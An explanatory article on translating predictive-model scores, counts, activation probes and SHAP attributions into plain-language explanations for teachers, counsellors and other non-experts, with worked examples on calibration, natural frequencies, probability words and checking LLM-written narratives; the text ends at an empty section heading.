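# Turning model scores, counts and internal readouts into explanations non-experts can use

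## What is translated, and for whom

A predictive model takes in data about a person or a case and returns a number. Schools, hospitals, banks and employment offices use such numbers to decide whom to check on, treat, lend to or help. Most of the people who make those decisions, or live with them, have never trained a model. They usually see a coloured label, a bar or a short paragraph that a person or program has made from the number, rather than the number itself. A raw signal is the number, or set of numbers, before anyone has put it into words. Translation is turning that signal into words, labels or pictures for a particular reader.

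Simple translations of model scores have existed for years. *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) describes Purdue University's Course Signals, which put a traffic light on each student's course page, with green for a high likelihood of succeeding. Explanations of why a model produced a score took longer to reach the public. The interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that the main readers of these explanations were still engineers and data scientists, who used them to audit models before release. Language models have since made it easier to write such explanations as prose. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues list six recent systems that do this. The motive, they write, is that numerical explanations require statistical literacy that domain experts, decision-makers and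 regulators typically lack.

### Four kinds of raw signal

A score is a single number about a case, often a probability. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) uses more than 40 features to estimate how likely each public middle-school student is to graduate from high school on time. Schools receive a list of names with a colour beside each one: green, yellow or red. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), red goes to students whose estimated chance of graduating is below 78.5%, margin of error included. A red mark can therefore stand beside the name of a student who will probably graduate. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that the system sorts students well, since nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on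 time against 70% of the high-risk group. But a counsellor who sees only the word "high-risk" is unlikely to guess that seven in ten of those students finish on schedule. (Whether a stated probability matches how often the event happens, which statisticians call calibration, is a separate matter again.)

A count records how many times something happened. *From Source-Based Quizzes to Reteaching Decisions* (Sun, 2026) describes ClassQuest, a prototype quiz tool for computing teachers, and works through an example with a made-up class of 30. On one question, 12 students answer correctly, three answer wrongly, five have written explanations that the teacher has not yet marked, and ten have no answer on record. Accuracy among the marked answers is 12 out of 15, or 80%. That figure is correct, but it excludes half the class, which a teacher who reads only "80% correct" could miss.

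A language model's activations are a less familiar signal. They are the long lists of numbers the model computes between receiving words and producing them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) took lists of 5,120 numbers from an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, and trained probes on them. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations by multiplying each number by a weight, adding up the results and converting the total to a value between 0 and 1. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, shows these values beside the chat as percentages for the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Other tools produce outputs that trained researchers still have to interpret with care, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The method introduced in that paper turns activations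 into free text instead, but the text can include confabulations, which are specific and fluent claims that are false.

The last kind is a feature attribution, a list of how much each input pushed one prediction up or down. Readers usually see it presented as "the main reasons" for a decision. It is easy to misread because each entry has meaning only in comparison with something else, so it needs a worked example.

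### SHAP values and an invented student

The most common feature attributions are SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. For one case with *M* features they satisfy

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

Here *f(x)* is the model's prediction for the case, φ₀ is the baseline (the average prediction, which one would expect knowing nothing about the case), and each φᵢ is the amount credited to feature *i*.

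Take an invented model that estimates the probability that a student will fail a course. Its inputs are not far-fetched: *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) cites real warning systems that draw on learning-platform records, e-book logs and even Wi-Fi connections. The baseline is 0.20, and for one student the model predicts 0.62. Her SHAP values are +0.25 for missed submissions, +0.15 for a falling quiz average, +0.05 for a long commute and −0.03 for frequent logins:

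$$0.20 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 - 0.03 = 0.62$$

Where does a figure like +0.25 come from? The method reveals the features to the model one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. In most models the order matters. Suppose that missed submissions, revealed first, lift the estimate from 0.20 to 0.50, and the quiz average then lifts it to 0.60. In the opposite order the quiz average lifts it from 0.20 to 0.40, and missed submissions from 0.40 to 0.60. Missed submissions have added 0.30 in one order and 0.20 in the other, and the SHAP value is the average, 0.25. The quiz average gets the mean of 0.10 and 0.20, which is 0.15. (The commute and the logins, in this invented case, add the same amount in every order.)

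The +0.25 is relative to an estimate made without knowing anything about the student's submissions, not one made knowing that she has submitted everything. It is therefore not the amount by which the estimate would drop if she handed in her work.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of this additive form meets three conditions. The entries must add up to the prediction; an absent feature must receive nothing; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, argue that there is still no single correct list of reasons for a prediction, because every method rests on assumptions that users rarely see.

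One assumption is the baseline. If the comparison group were students on the same difficult course, and the model's average prediction for them were 0.40, the invented student's entries would have to add up to 0.22 instead of 0.42. Another assumption is how to fill in a feature whose value is treated as unknown. A program can use values from students in general, which may pair excellent quiz results with a record of missed work that no real student has. Or it can use only values consistent with the student's known features. The two approaches agree when the features are independent, but a student's submissions and quiz results are surely not. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the second approach, and offer the independence assumption as an approximation that makes the computation easier. Different attribution methods disagree even more. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna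 and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features.

### The readers and what they have to do

A non-expert overseer is a person who must judge, use or contest a model's output without training in machine learning. Many are experts in another field. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello et al., 2025) sorts the audiences for explanations by role: developers and researchers; owners; regulators; domain experts, such as doctors and bankers; and end users and society, including patients and bank customers. The reader's next task probably matters more than their role in deciding what a translation should contain.

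Some readers must decide whether to accept or overrule a model's recommendation. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (2023) describes pulp-mill operators who do this, relying heavily on their own experience. They need to know any reasons to doubt the specific recommendation in front of them. School counsellors, by contrast, have to intervene. In Wisconsin, they mostly use the DEWS predictions to triage students entering ninth grade. A ranking may be enough for deciding whom to see first, but it doesn't help counsellors decide what to say to the student.

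Learning analytics dashboards show students data about their learning activity or skills. They can help students steer their own study, but Deriyeva and Paassen (2025), in *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, point out that this depends on how interpretable the data are. *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable* (2025) adds that a dashboard helps students less if they cannot connect it with their own experiences and goals.

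Explanations are also for people about whom somebody else decides. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, distinguish decision-makers, who can act on a prediction, from decision subjects, who can only respond, appeal or contest. A refused loan applicant needs to know which facts the lender used, whether they are right and what would have changed the outcome. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) likewise separates the needs of affected people, who seek recourse, from those of decision-makers, who want to make informed decisions with appropriate trust. To contest a prediction, people must also know that it exists. The students whom The Markup interviewed were surprised to learn that DEWS existed, and the state's guide for schools did not mention race, gender or eligibility for subsidised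 lunches among the inputs.

According to the summary in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), the IEEE P7001 transparency standard suggests that end users might want answers to "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if ...?" SHAP values address the first question, but answering the second requires changing an input and running the model again.

### From the model to an action

Between the model's computation and the reader's action lie several steps, and each can fail in its own way.

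1. The model computes an output. The output may be wrong: Liu and colleagues report that the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside evaluation while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.
2. A tool extracts a signal from the model or from its records. The signal may misdescribe its source, as when ClassQuest, in a case that Sun constructed, marked three students as missing a question that nobody had offered them.
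3. Someone, often a designer who has long since left the project, selects which part of the signal to show. The selection may leave out what the reader needed; TalkTuner by default displays only the top guess for each attribute, and the runner-up stays hidden until the user opens a menu.
4. A person, a template or a language model puts the selection into words or pictures. The wording may depart from the signal, for instance by turning a factor that lowered the risk into one that raised it.
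5. A person reads the result and acts. The reader may misunderstand it, ignore it or use it for something else: middle schools in Racine, The Markup found, once used DEWS to choose students for a programme that sent disruptive pupils to a separate classroom.

Faithfulness is the agreement between an explanation and what it describes. The text has to be faithful to the signal, and the signal has to be faithful to the model. A paragraph can report every SHAP value correctly even though the values give a poor picture of the model. It can also be faithful to a model that is wrong about the student. Readers normally see only the finished text and may not notice either problem, because plausibility, how convincing an explanation seems, does not depend on faithfulness.

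### Four questions that one paragraph can blur

Suppose a program sends the invented student's teacher this message: "She has a 62% chance of failing. She is struggling because she has stopped handing in work and has a long commute. She should keep logging in regularly." Most of this goes beyond the signal, though it reads naturally enough.

The first sentence correctly reports the model's prediction, a 0.62 probability of failing this course, but leaves out that the figure is an estimate from a model.

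The SHAP values explain why the model made its prediction, given their baseline and other assumptions. They describe the model's arithmetic, so they would be just as accurate if the student went on to pass with distinction. The message presents them as the answer to a different question and never addresses why the model made the prediction.

The list cannot show why the student is struggling. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state and that hold even more rarely. Missed submissions may result from illness, a night job or a broken laptop, and the model has no column for any of these. The commute itself may do her no harm; students with long commutes may more often have jobs, which take up their time. The teacher would learn more here by talking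 to the student than by using a better attribution method.

The advice about logins shows that an attribution can be a poor guide to what the teacher should do. Frequent logins lowered the estimate by 0.03, presumably because students who log in often also tend to study. A student who opened the page ten times a day without reading it might lower her score but learn nothing.

Liu and colleagues formalize the difference between ranking people by risk and ranking them by benefit. Let *Y*(0) be a person's outcome without help, *Y*(1) the outcome with it, and *X* what the institution knows about the person. Ranking by risk uses the expected value of *Y*(0) given *X*. Ranking by benefit uses the expected difference *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) given *X*, which a model trained only to predict failure does not provide. Suppose tutoring would cut the invented student's risk from 0.62 to 0.58 and a classmate's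 from 0.40 to 0.20. If only one place is available, she gets it under a ranking by risk, and the classmate gets it under a ranking by benefit. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to put the neediest first, but they object that institutions often make this choice without noticing.

The Wisconsin results suggest that the gap is practical. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the cut-off between risk categories, who should be much alike apart from the label. They estimated that the higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the true effect could be zero. One reason, they conjecture, is that schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a high-risk prediction into effective help. A superintendent similarly told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure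 it out.'" Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could have chosen students for help just as effectively from facts about their schools and districts, without any individual scores to explain. Prediction tied to a specific form of help has done better in at least one case. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven protocol for advising students raised graduation rates by seven percentage points.

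## Saying what a score or a count means

The message about the invented student gave her a 62% chance of failing because the model's output was 0.62. But many models produce numbers between 0 and 1 that can't be read as probabilities. A program should report 0.62 as a 62% chance only if about 62% of students with similar scores fail.

### When 0.62 is a 62% chance

Suppose a school looks up 100 past students with scores close to 0.62. If about 62 of them failed, and the match is as good at other scores, the model is calibrated. With *s* for the score and *Y* = 1 for a fail, calibration means

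$$P(Y = 1 \mid s = p) = p \quad \text{for every score } p$$

If only 45 of the 100 failed, "a 62% chance" overstates the risk by 17 points. The school doesn't need a new model to fix this, because it can report 45% for scores in that range. (That figure is rough too. With 100 past students behind it, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 35% to 55%.)

Researchers often sum up calibration in one figure, the expected calibration error. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, apply it to language models' confidence in their answers, but it works the same way for risk scores. One sorts the cases into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of students who failed, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

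$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{average score}_m - \text{share failing}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here *n*ₘ is the number of students in bin *m* and *N* is the number in all bins. The calibration error can be low even when the scores in one bin are far off. Suppose 800 students have an average score of 0.10 and 80 of them fail, while another 200 have an average score of 0.80 and 120 of them fail. The gap is zero in the first bin and 0.20 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. Yet messages about the high-scoring students, the ones teachers will act on, overstate the risk by 20 percentage points on average.

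A calibrated model can still be useless. If a fifth of students fail, a model that gives every student a score of 0.20 is perfectly calibrated, but a counsellor cannot use it to decide whom to see first. It lacks discrimination, the ability to separate students who fail from students who pass. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen student who fails has a higher score than a randomly chosen student who passes. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Halving every score from a calibrated model ruins its calibration but leaves the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged.

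What a program can truthfully write about 0.62 therefore depends on what its developers have checked:

| What the developers know about the scores | Wording that fits |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the output itself | "The model gave her a score of 0.62." |
| Students with higher scores fail more often | "Her score is higher than those of 90% of students on the course." |
| Scores match failure rates | "Of 100 students with scores like hers, about 62 fail the course." |

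Even with the last wording, the reader still needs to know what counts as failing and by when, since a student who fails the January test may still pass the course in June. The reader also needs to know which group the 100 students come from. Suppose 100 students score 0.60 and 60 of them fail, so the score looks calibrated. If 20 of the 50 full-time students fail and 40 of the 50 part-time students fail, the rates are 40% and 80%, and "60%" is wrong for both groups. Narrowing the group makes the figure more specific but leaves fewer past cases to estimate it from. No rule settles how narrow the group should be, but the message can at least name the group it uses.

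Past students received whatever help the school usually gave, so the 62% is a forecast for a student who gets that same help. If a warning leads to extra help that works, the figure will be too high.

### A flag among 1,000 students

Many systems show teachers a flag instead of a score. Suppose 200 of a school's 1,000 students will fail, and the system flags 150 of them. It also flags 120 of the 800 who will pass.

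| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 120 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 680 | 730 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the flagged students, 150 out of 270 fail, or 56%. Of the others, 50 out of 730 fail, or 7%.

A teacher who sees only "at risk" beside a student's name cannot work out either figure. She might think the student is almost certain to fail, or that the label is a routine caution the system gives to half the class.

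"The system detects 75% of students who fail" is accurate, and it helps a head teacher decide whether to keep the system. A class teacher needs to know how likely a flagged student is to fail. That figure is 56% here, but she could easily misread the sentence as saying it is 75%. The error would be much larger in a school where only 40 students in 1,000 fail. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the system would flag 30 students who fail and 144 who pass. It would still detect 75% of the students who fail, but only 17% of flagged students would fail.

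The plain frequencies take more words: "Of the 270 students we flagged, 150 failed and 120 passed. Of the 730 we did not flag, 50 failed." A teacher can see from this that a flag is a good reason to check on a student, that nearly half the flagged students pass anyway, and that a quarter of the failures come from unflagged students. Because the counts describe groups, she is also less likely to read a flag as a verdict on one student.

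### Why counts are easier than percentages

Natural frequencies are whole-number counts that keep the link between a group and its parts, such as 150 of the 200 students who fail. The same problem in percentages gives the reader a failure rate of 20%, a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. To find the chance that a flagged student fails, she needs Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.20}{0.75 \times 0.20 + 0.15 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.15}{0.27} \approx 0.56$$

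With counts, she only has to divide 150 by 150 + 120.

Few people answer the percentage version correctly. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which about 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and about 24% with natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015), medical students were correct 7% of the time with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. Drawing the groups as a branching tree also helps. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021), participants solved 6% of problems from a text with probabilities, 42% from a text with frequencies and 60% from a frequency tree.

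Psychologists disagree about why people understand counts more easily than probabilities. One account, which Fenwick and colleagues trace to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, is that people meet events as counts in ordinary life and have simple strategies for handling them. The rival account is that counts help because they show how one group sits inside another, which a good diagram of probabilities could also show. The two accounts mostly lead to the same advice for someone writing messages to teachers.

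Many readers still have trouble with natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants converted the counts back into probabilities and then struggled with the calculation. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that the benefit went mainly to those who were already good with numbers. But participants in these experiments had to work out the answer themselves, whereas a school's message can give teachers the answer directly, such as "150 of the 270 flagged students failed."

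### Cutting a score into bands

Traffic-light colors and labels like "high-risk" come from cutting a continuous score at one or more thresholds. Suppose a school flags every student with a score of 0.50 or more. A student at 0.49 gets no flag and a student at 0.51 gets one, so the flag exaggerates a difference that a single late quiz might account for. It also hides the much larger difference between the student at 0.51 and one at 0.95, because both are flagged.

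Moving the threshold also changes what the label means. If the school in the example lowers its threshold, it might flag 180 of the 200 students who fail and 320 of the 800 who pass. It would then miss 20 failing students instead of 50, but the chance that a flagged student fails would drop from 56% to 36%. The red mark would look the same as last year, so a teacher would have no reason to suspect the change.

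The model can't determine the right threshold, because that depends on how bad it is to flag a student who would have passed and how bad it is to miss one who will fail. If checking on a student takes an hour of staff time, and the school is willing to use up to five hours to reach one student who would otherwise fail, then a check is worthwhile whenever the probability of failing is above 1/5, assuming the check helps and the score is calibrated. The same school might want a much higher threshold for moving a student to a separate class, so one set of colours would not work for both decisions.

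Bands are useful because a counsellor with 300 names can scan colours faster than decimals, and because a band does not imply that the model is precise enough to distinguish 0.62 from 0.63. Printing the score or a frequency beside the colour keeps these advantages and shows the reader who is close to a cutoff.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

Words such as "likely" and "unlikely" are bands too, but the reader supplies the thresholds. Even official bodies disagree about the thresholds. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) compares several of their scales. "Likely" covers 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66% to 100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60% to 90% at NATO. In the US intelligence agencies' guidelines, it means 55% to 80%. The invented student's 62% would count as "likely" for NATO and the US agencies but not for the other two.

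Ordinary readers vary far more. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand such terms in messages about health:

| Term | Pooled average | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0–85% |
| Common | 59% | 10–100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 20–100% |

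The averages fall in a sensible order, but the ranges overlap so much that one patient's estimate for "rare" can be higher than another's for "common". European rules for medicine leaflets use "rare" only for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, so the average reader overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found on whether people prefer words or numbers, most participants preferred numbers, either alone or together with words.

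Readers rarely look at the tables organisations publish to define their probability phrases. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, if a phrase officially means 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

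Without any definitions, the average overlap was 32%. Printing the range in brackets after the phrase raised it to 66%. A link to the table gave 39%, and a note that appeared when the reader hovered over the phrase gave 40%. Fewer than half of the people with the link ever opened the table. Dashboard designers who put the numbers in a pop-up will probably see a similarly small improvement.

Readers disagreed more about negative phrases than positive ones. Their best guesses for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely". If the pattern holds for messages about students, readers will disagree more about what "unlikely to pass" means than about what "likely to fail" means, though a teacher may have good reasons to prefer the gentler phrase.

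### When a language model picks the word

When a program sends 0.62 to a language model and asks for a friendly sentence, the model chooses which word describes the score. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number on 11 probability words. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave values close to human ones for most of them. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. People also disagreed about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50.

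Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to express it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. This is close to what a translation program has to do. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but for a few the match was statistically no better than chance.

Even when people agree on what a word means, a model may not use it when it should. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the numerical values people assign to 115 expressions of uncertainty and used them to score the hedges in answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance. Duan and colleagues then gave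 each expression the value that best predicted whether the model's answers were correct. A developer would have to repeat this calibration for each model. If the program already has a calibrated probability, such as 0.62, it is simpler to print the number.

### Confidence that comes from the wording

Often readers see no number and judge how sure a language model is from the way it writes. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well this works. For multiple-choice and trivia questions, they recorded the model's internal probability that its answer was right. They showed 301 participants the questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not these probabilities, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct.

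The models' default explanations left out usable information about how reliable the models were. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only about 0.60, not far above guessing. Readers were also worse calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by being too confident.

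In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Each opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in a long version, a short version and a version with no reasons. Readers adjusted their estimates to the opening words. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for versions with no reasons.

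Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, with hesitant text for low values and assured text for high ones. Both gaps narrowed. Three crude bands of wording helped because the default text had conveyed so little of that confidence. Participants became better at noticing when the model was probably wrong, but their own answers did not improve because they knew too little about the subjects to find the right answer themselves. A teacher who knows the student may be better able to correct a model's mistake.

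The models in the study (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are old, and newer ones may write with more or less confidence. The effect of length seems more likely to last, because it comes from how people respond to longer explanations. The study tested this effect on quiz answers but not on risk scores. If it applies to both, three paragraphs of reasons for a score of 0.62 could make the prediction seem more certain than the number alone would.

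### Showing uncertainty beside a prediction

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, tested whether it helps people to see how unsure a model is, using 445 participants recruited online. Each participant read short descriptions of individuals and made a two-way judgement, such as whether a student would pass or fail, whether a borrower was a good credit risk, or whether someone's income was above a certain level. One group had no help, another saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction together with a picture of its estimated probability.

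The prediction alone raised accuracy a good deal. Adding the probability raised it a little further, though this second gain was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). People who saw the probability were also better at knowing when their own answers were right. Few people beat the model even so, with 7 of 148 doing so when they saw the probability and 2 of 150 when they saw the prediction alone.

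A second experiment with 600 people compared four displays. Some showed a single estimate and others a spread of estimates, either as a needle on a dial or as a plot of dots. Marusich and colleagues found no meaningful difference, though they had expected the richer displays to do better. A plain figure may therefore be enough.

The uncertainty estimates in these experiments were better than most real systems could offer. To produce them, the researchers ran 100 slightly altered copies of each case through the model and looked at the resulting probabilities. They then checked the estimates against the true outcomes before showing them to anyone. A school making predictions in October could not do this check because it does not have June's results, and Marusich and colleagues say their method is not meant for live use. The experiments show that good uncertainty estimates can help lay readers,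 but they don't show how much poor estimates would hurt.

### What a login count measures

A count means little without a denominator, though counts can seem safer than scores because no model has to estimate them. Missing three assignments out of four is worse than missing three out of 30. Even a correct percentage can leave out half a class, as the ClassQuest example showed.

Login counts are usually divided by time or opportunity, which statisticians call exposure. A student with 12 logins in the three weeks since she joined the course has logged in more often (four times a week) than a classmate with 20 logins in ten weeks (twice a week). Counts of classroom talk likewise need the length of the lesson. One course may set three online quizzes a week and another may use the platform only for handing in essays, so the same login count can be low in the first and high in the second. A count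 of zero can mean that the student never logged in or that the system was not recording.

Small counts can vary a lot by chance. If a student averages four logins a week, and each login is independent of the others, her weekly count will typically vary from that average by about √4 = 2. Two logins one week and six the next would be unremarkable, even though a program could accurately report that her activity had tripled.

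Even with the right denominator, a login count records only how often someone opened a session with the student's account, not what the student did next. A student who downloads the readings on Monday and works offline all week gets a count of one, while another whose phone keeps losing the connection may get 30. A teacher who uses logins to judge effort or interest is relying on a proxy, which is a measurable substitute for something the teacher can't measure.

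Consider how far a message can drift from the record:

- "The platform recorded four logins on her account between 1 and 28 March." This reports the count and the period.
- "She logged in less often than most of her classmates." This adds a comparison, which is fair if the classmates had the same tasks and were enrolled for the same time.
- "Her engagement is low." This adds a claim about her attention or effort, which nobody measured.
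- "She is losing interest in the course." This adds a change over time and a state of mind.

A developer could justify calling login counts "engagement" by showing that, on this course, they agree with more direct evidence, such as teachers' observations or the work students hand in. The evidence would have to come from similar students, because a proxy that works for those with a laptop at home may fail for those who share one. The count could also stop being a good proxy once students learn that teachers are watching it, since logging in is much easier than studying.

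A login count can help predict failure without measuring engagement. Frequent logins lowered the hypothetical student's estimated risk, and that pattern may be reliable whatever its cause, which would justify using logins in the model. But the school would need to know what she does after logging in before telling her teacher that she is engaged.

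## Whether the text says what the signal says

A narrative explanation is a short prose account of a prediction, and today a language model usually writes it from a table of feature attributions. It explains the prediction only if the text matches the table and the table describes the model. A developer can check the text by comparing it with the table. Checking the table against the model is harder, and most tools that write narratives are built on the assumption that the two match.

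### An accurate paraphrase that misleads

Suppose a school has a much simpler model than the one that scored the invented student. It uses only submissions, and outputs 0.50 for a student who has missed any and 0.10 for a student who has missed none. The school also records library visits, which the model does not use. Half the students have missed submissions, and they happen to be the same half who never visit the library.

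The baseline is 0.30, so the SHAP values for a student in this half must add up to 0.20. Suppose the program fills in unknown features only with values that fit the known ones, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition. If it reveals her submissions first, the expected prediction rises from 0.30 to 0.50, and her library visits add nothing. If it reveals her library visits first, the expected prediction also rises to 0.50, because every student in the records who avoids the library has missed submissions. Each feature gets the average of 0.20 and 0, which is +0.10.

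A language model might turn this into "Her missed submissions and her absence from the library raised the estimate equally." The sentence matches the table. But a teacher would surely take it to mean that the model used library visits, and might tell the student to go to the library, even though ten visits a week would leave her score at 0.50.

A program that fills in unknown features with values from students in general would give +0.20 to submissions and nothing to library visits. Both programs' calculations are correct, but this one measures how much the model's output depends on each input, while the other measures how much each fact helps to guess the prediction.

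### When attribution methods disagree

Real methods can differ far more than this. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), in which Krishna and colleagues found wide disagreement among six methods, also includes tests on images. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of one case, and KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by sampling. The two largely agreed about which segments of an image mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both work from how the output responds to changes in single pixels, but their results had a correlation of only 0.001. A developer using Integrated Gradients and another using SmoothGrad could both describe their results accurately and still give readers unrelated accounts of the same prediction.

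Sarpong and Commey argue that many reported disagreements between attribution methods are not contradictions, because the methods compute different quantities. They recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features and fill in unknown features in the same way. If one method ranks the features differently each time it runs with identical settings, the method itself is unstable. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet all of a short list of intuitive conditions, so better engineering won't remove every disagreement. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) links some misreadings to the choice of baseline and to how charts display the results.

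This defence makes sense to a specialist who can compare the methods' assumptions. A refused loan applicant gets one paragraph and has no reason to suspect that another method would have produced a different one. The text can at least state the comparison ("compared with the average applicant"). Before a program presents any reasons as "the main reasons", its developer can also check whether the same ones rank highest with another reasonable baseline or method.

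### From a table to a checked paragraph

Zytek and colleagues set out the basic design for systems that write such paragraphs in *Explingo* (2024). In their system, a language model called the Narrator turns an attribution into prose, and a Grader scores the result. Later systems have kept writing and scoring separate and added a step in which the model revises its draft.

The process starts with a table. Explingo's Narrator receives the name, value and SHAP contribution of each feature. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, added each feature's average and a short description, sorted the rows by the size of the contribution and kept only the top four. For the invented student, the table might look like this:

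| Feature | Her value | Average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed submissions | 6 | 2 | +0.25 |
| Change in quiz average | −14 points | −1 point | +0.15 |
| Commute | 70 minutes | 35 minutes | +0.05 |
| Logins per week | 9 | 5 | −0.03 |

The program then puts the table into a prompt, along with the predicted probability, an explanation of SHAP values and rules for the text. Explingo also supplies a few sample narratives for the model to imitate. Detailed instructions make the text much more accurate. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave four language models from 2024 the same data with either a brief or a detailed prompt. With the brief prompt, the models gave the right direction for 77% to 92% of the features and the right importance rank for 64% to 80%. With the detailed prompt, these figures rose to 96% to 99% for direction and 82% to 93% for rank.

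Next the model writes a draft. Suppose it produces this:

"The model estimates a 62% chance that she will fail. Her six missed submissions raised the estimate most. Her 70-minute commute, which leaves less time for study, had the second-largest effect. The 14-point fall in her quiz average also raised the estimate. Her nine logins a week raised it slightly, since they suggest she finds the material hard."

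It reads well, and a teacher would have no reason to doubt it. To check it, a second language model reads the draft without seeing the SHAP values and notes each feature's rank, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the estimate) and its value. An ordinary program then compares these notes with the table:

| Feature | Rank in table / draft | Sign in table / draft | Value in table / draft |
|---|---|---|---|
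| Missed submissions | 1 / 1 | + / + | 6 / 6 |
| Change in quiz average | 2 / 3 | + / + | −14 / −14 |
| Commute | 3 / 2 | + / + | 70 / 70 |
| Logins per week | 4 / 4 | − / + | 9 / 9 |

The draft gets two ranks out of four right, three signs out of four and all four values. (A single swap counts as two rank errors, which is one reason rank accuracy tends to be the lowest of the three.)

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this check on 60 narratives generated from tables with shuffled SHAP values, and it flagged all 60. They also tested it on 60 narratives they wrote themselves, and it flagged eight. One of the eight was a false alarm, but the other seven contained real errors or ambiguous wording, so even researchers who know what SHAP values mean make mistakes when describing them in prose.

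Explingo's Grader instead scores each narrative for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that Explingo's narratives did well on accuracy and completeness but were sometimes too long. Such scores can help a developer choose between models, but they don't show which sentence to fix, as a list of mismatches does.

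### What revision fixes

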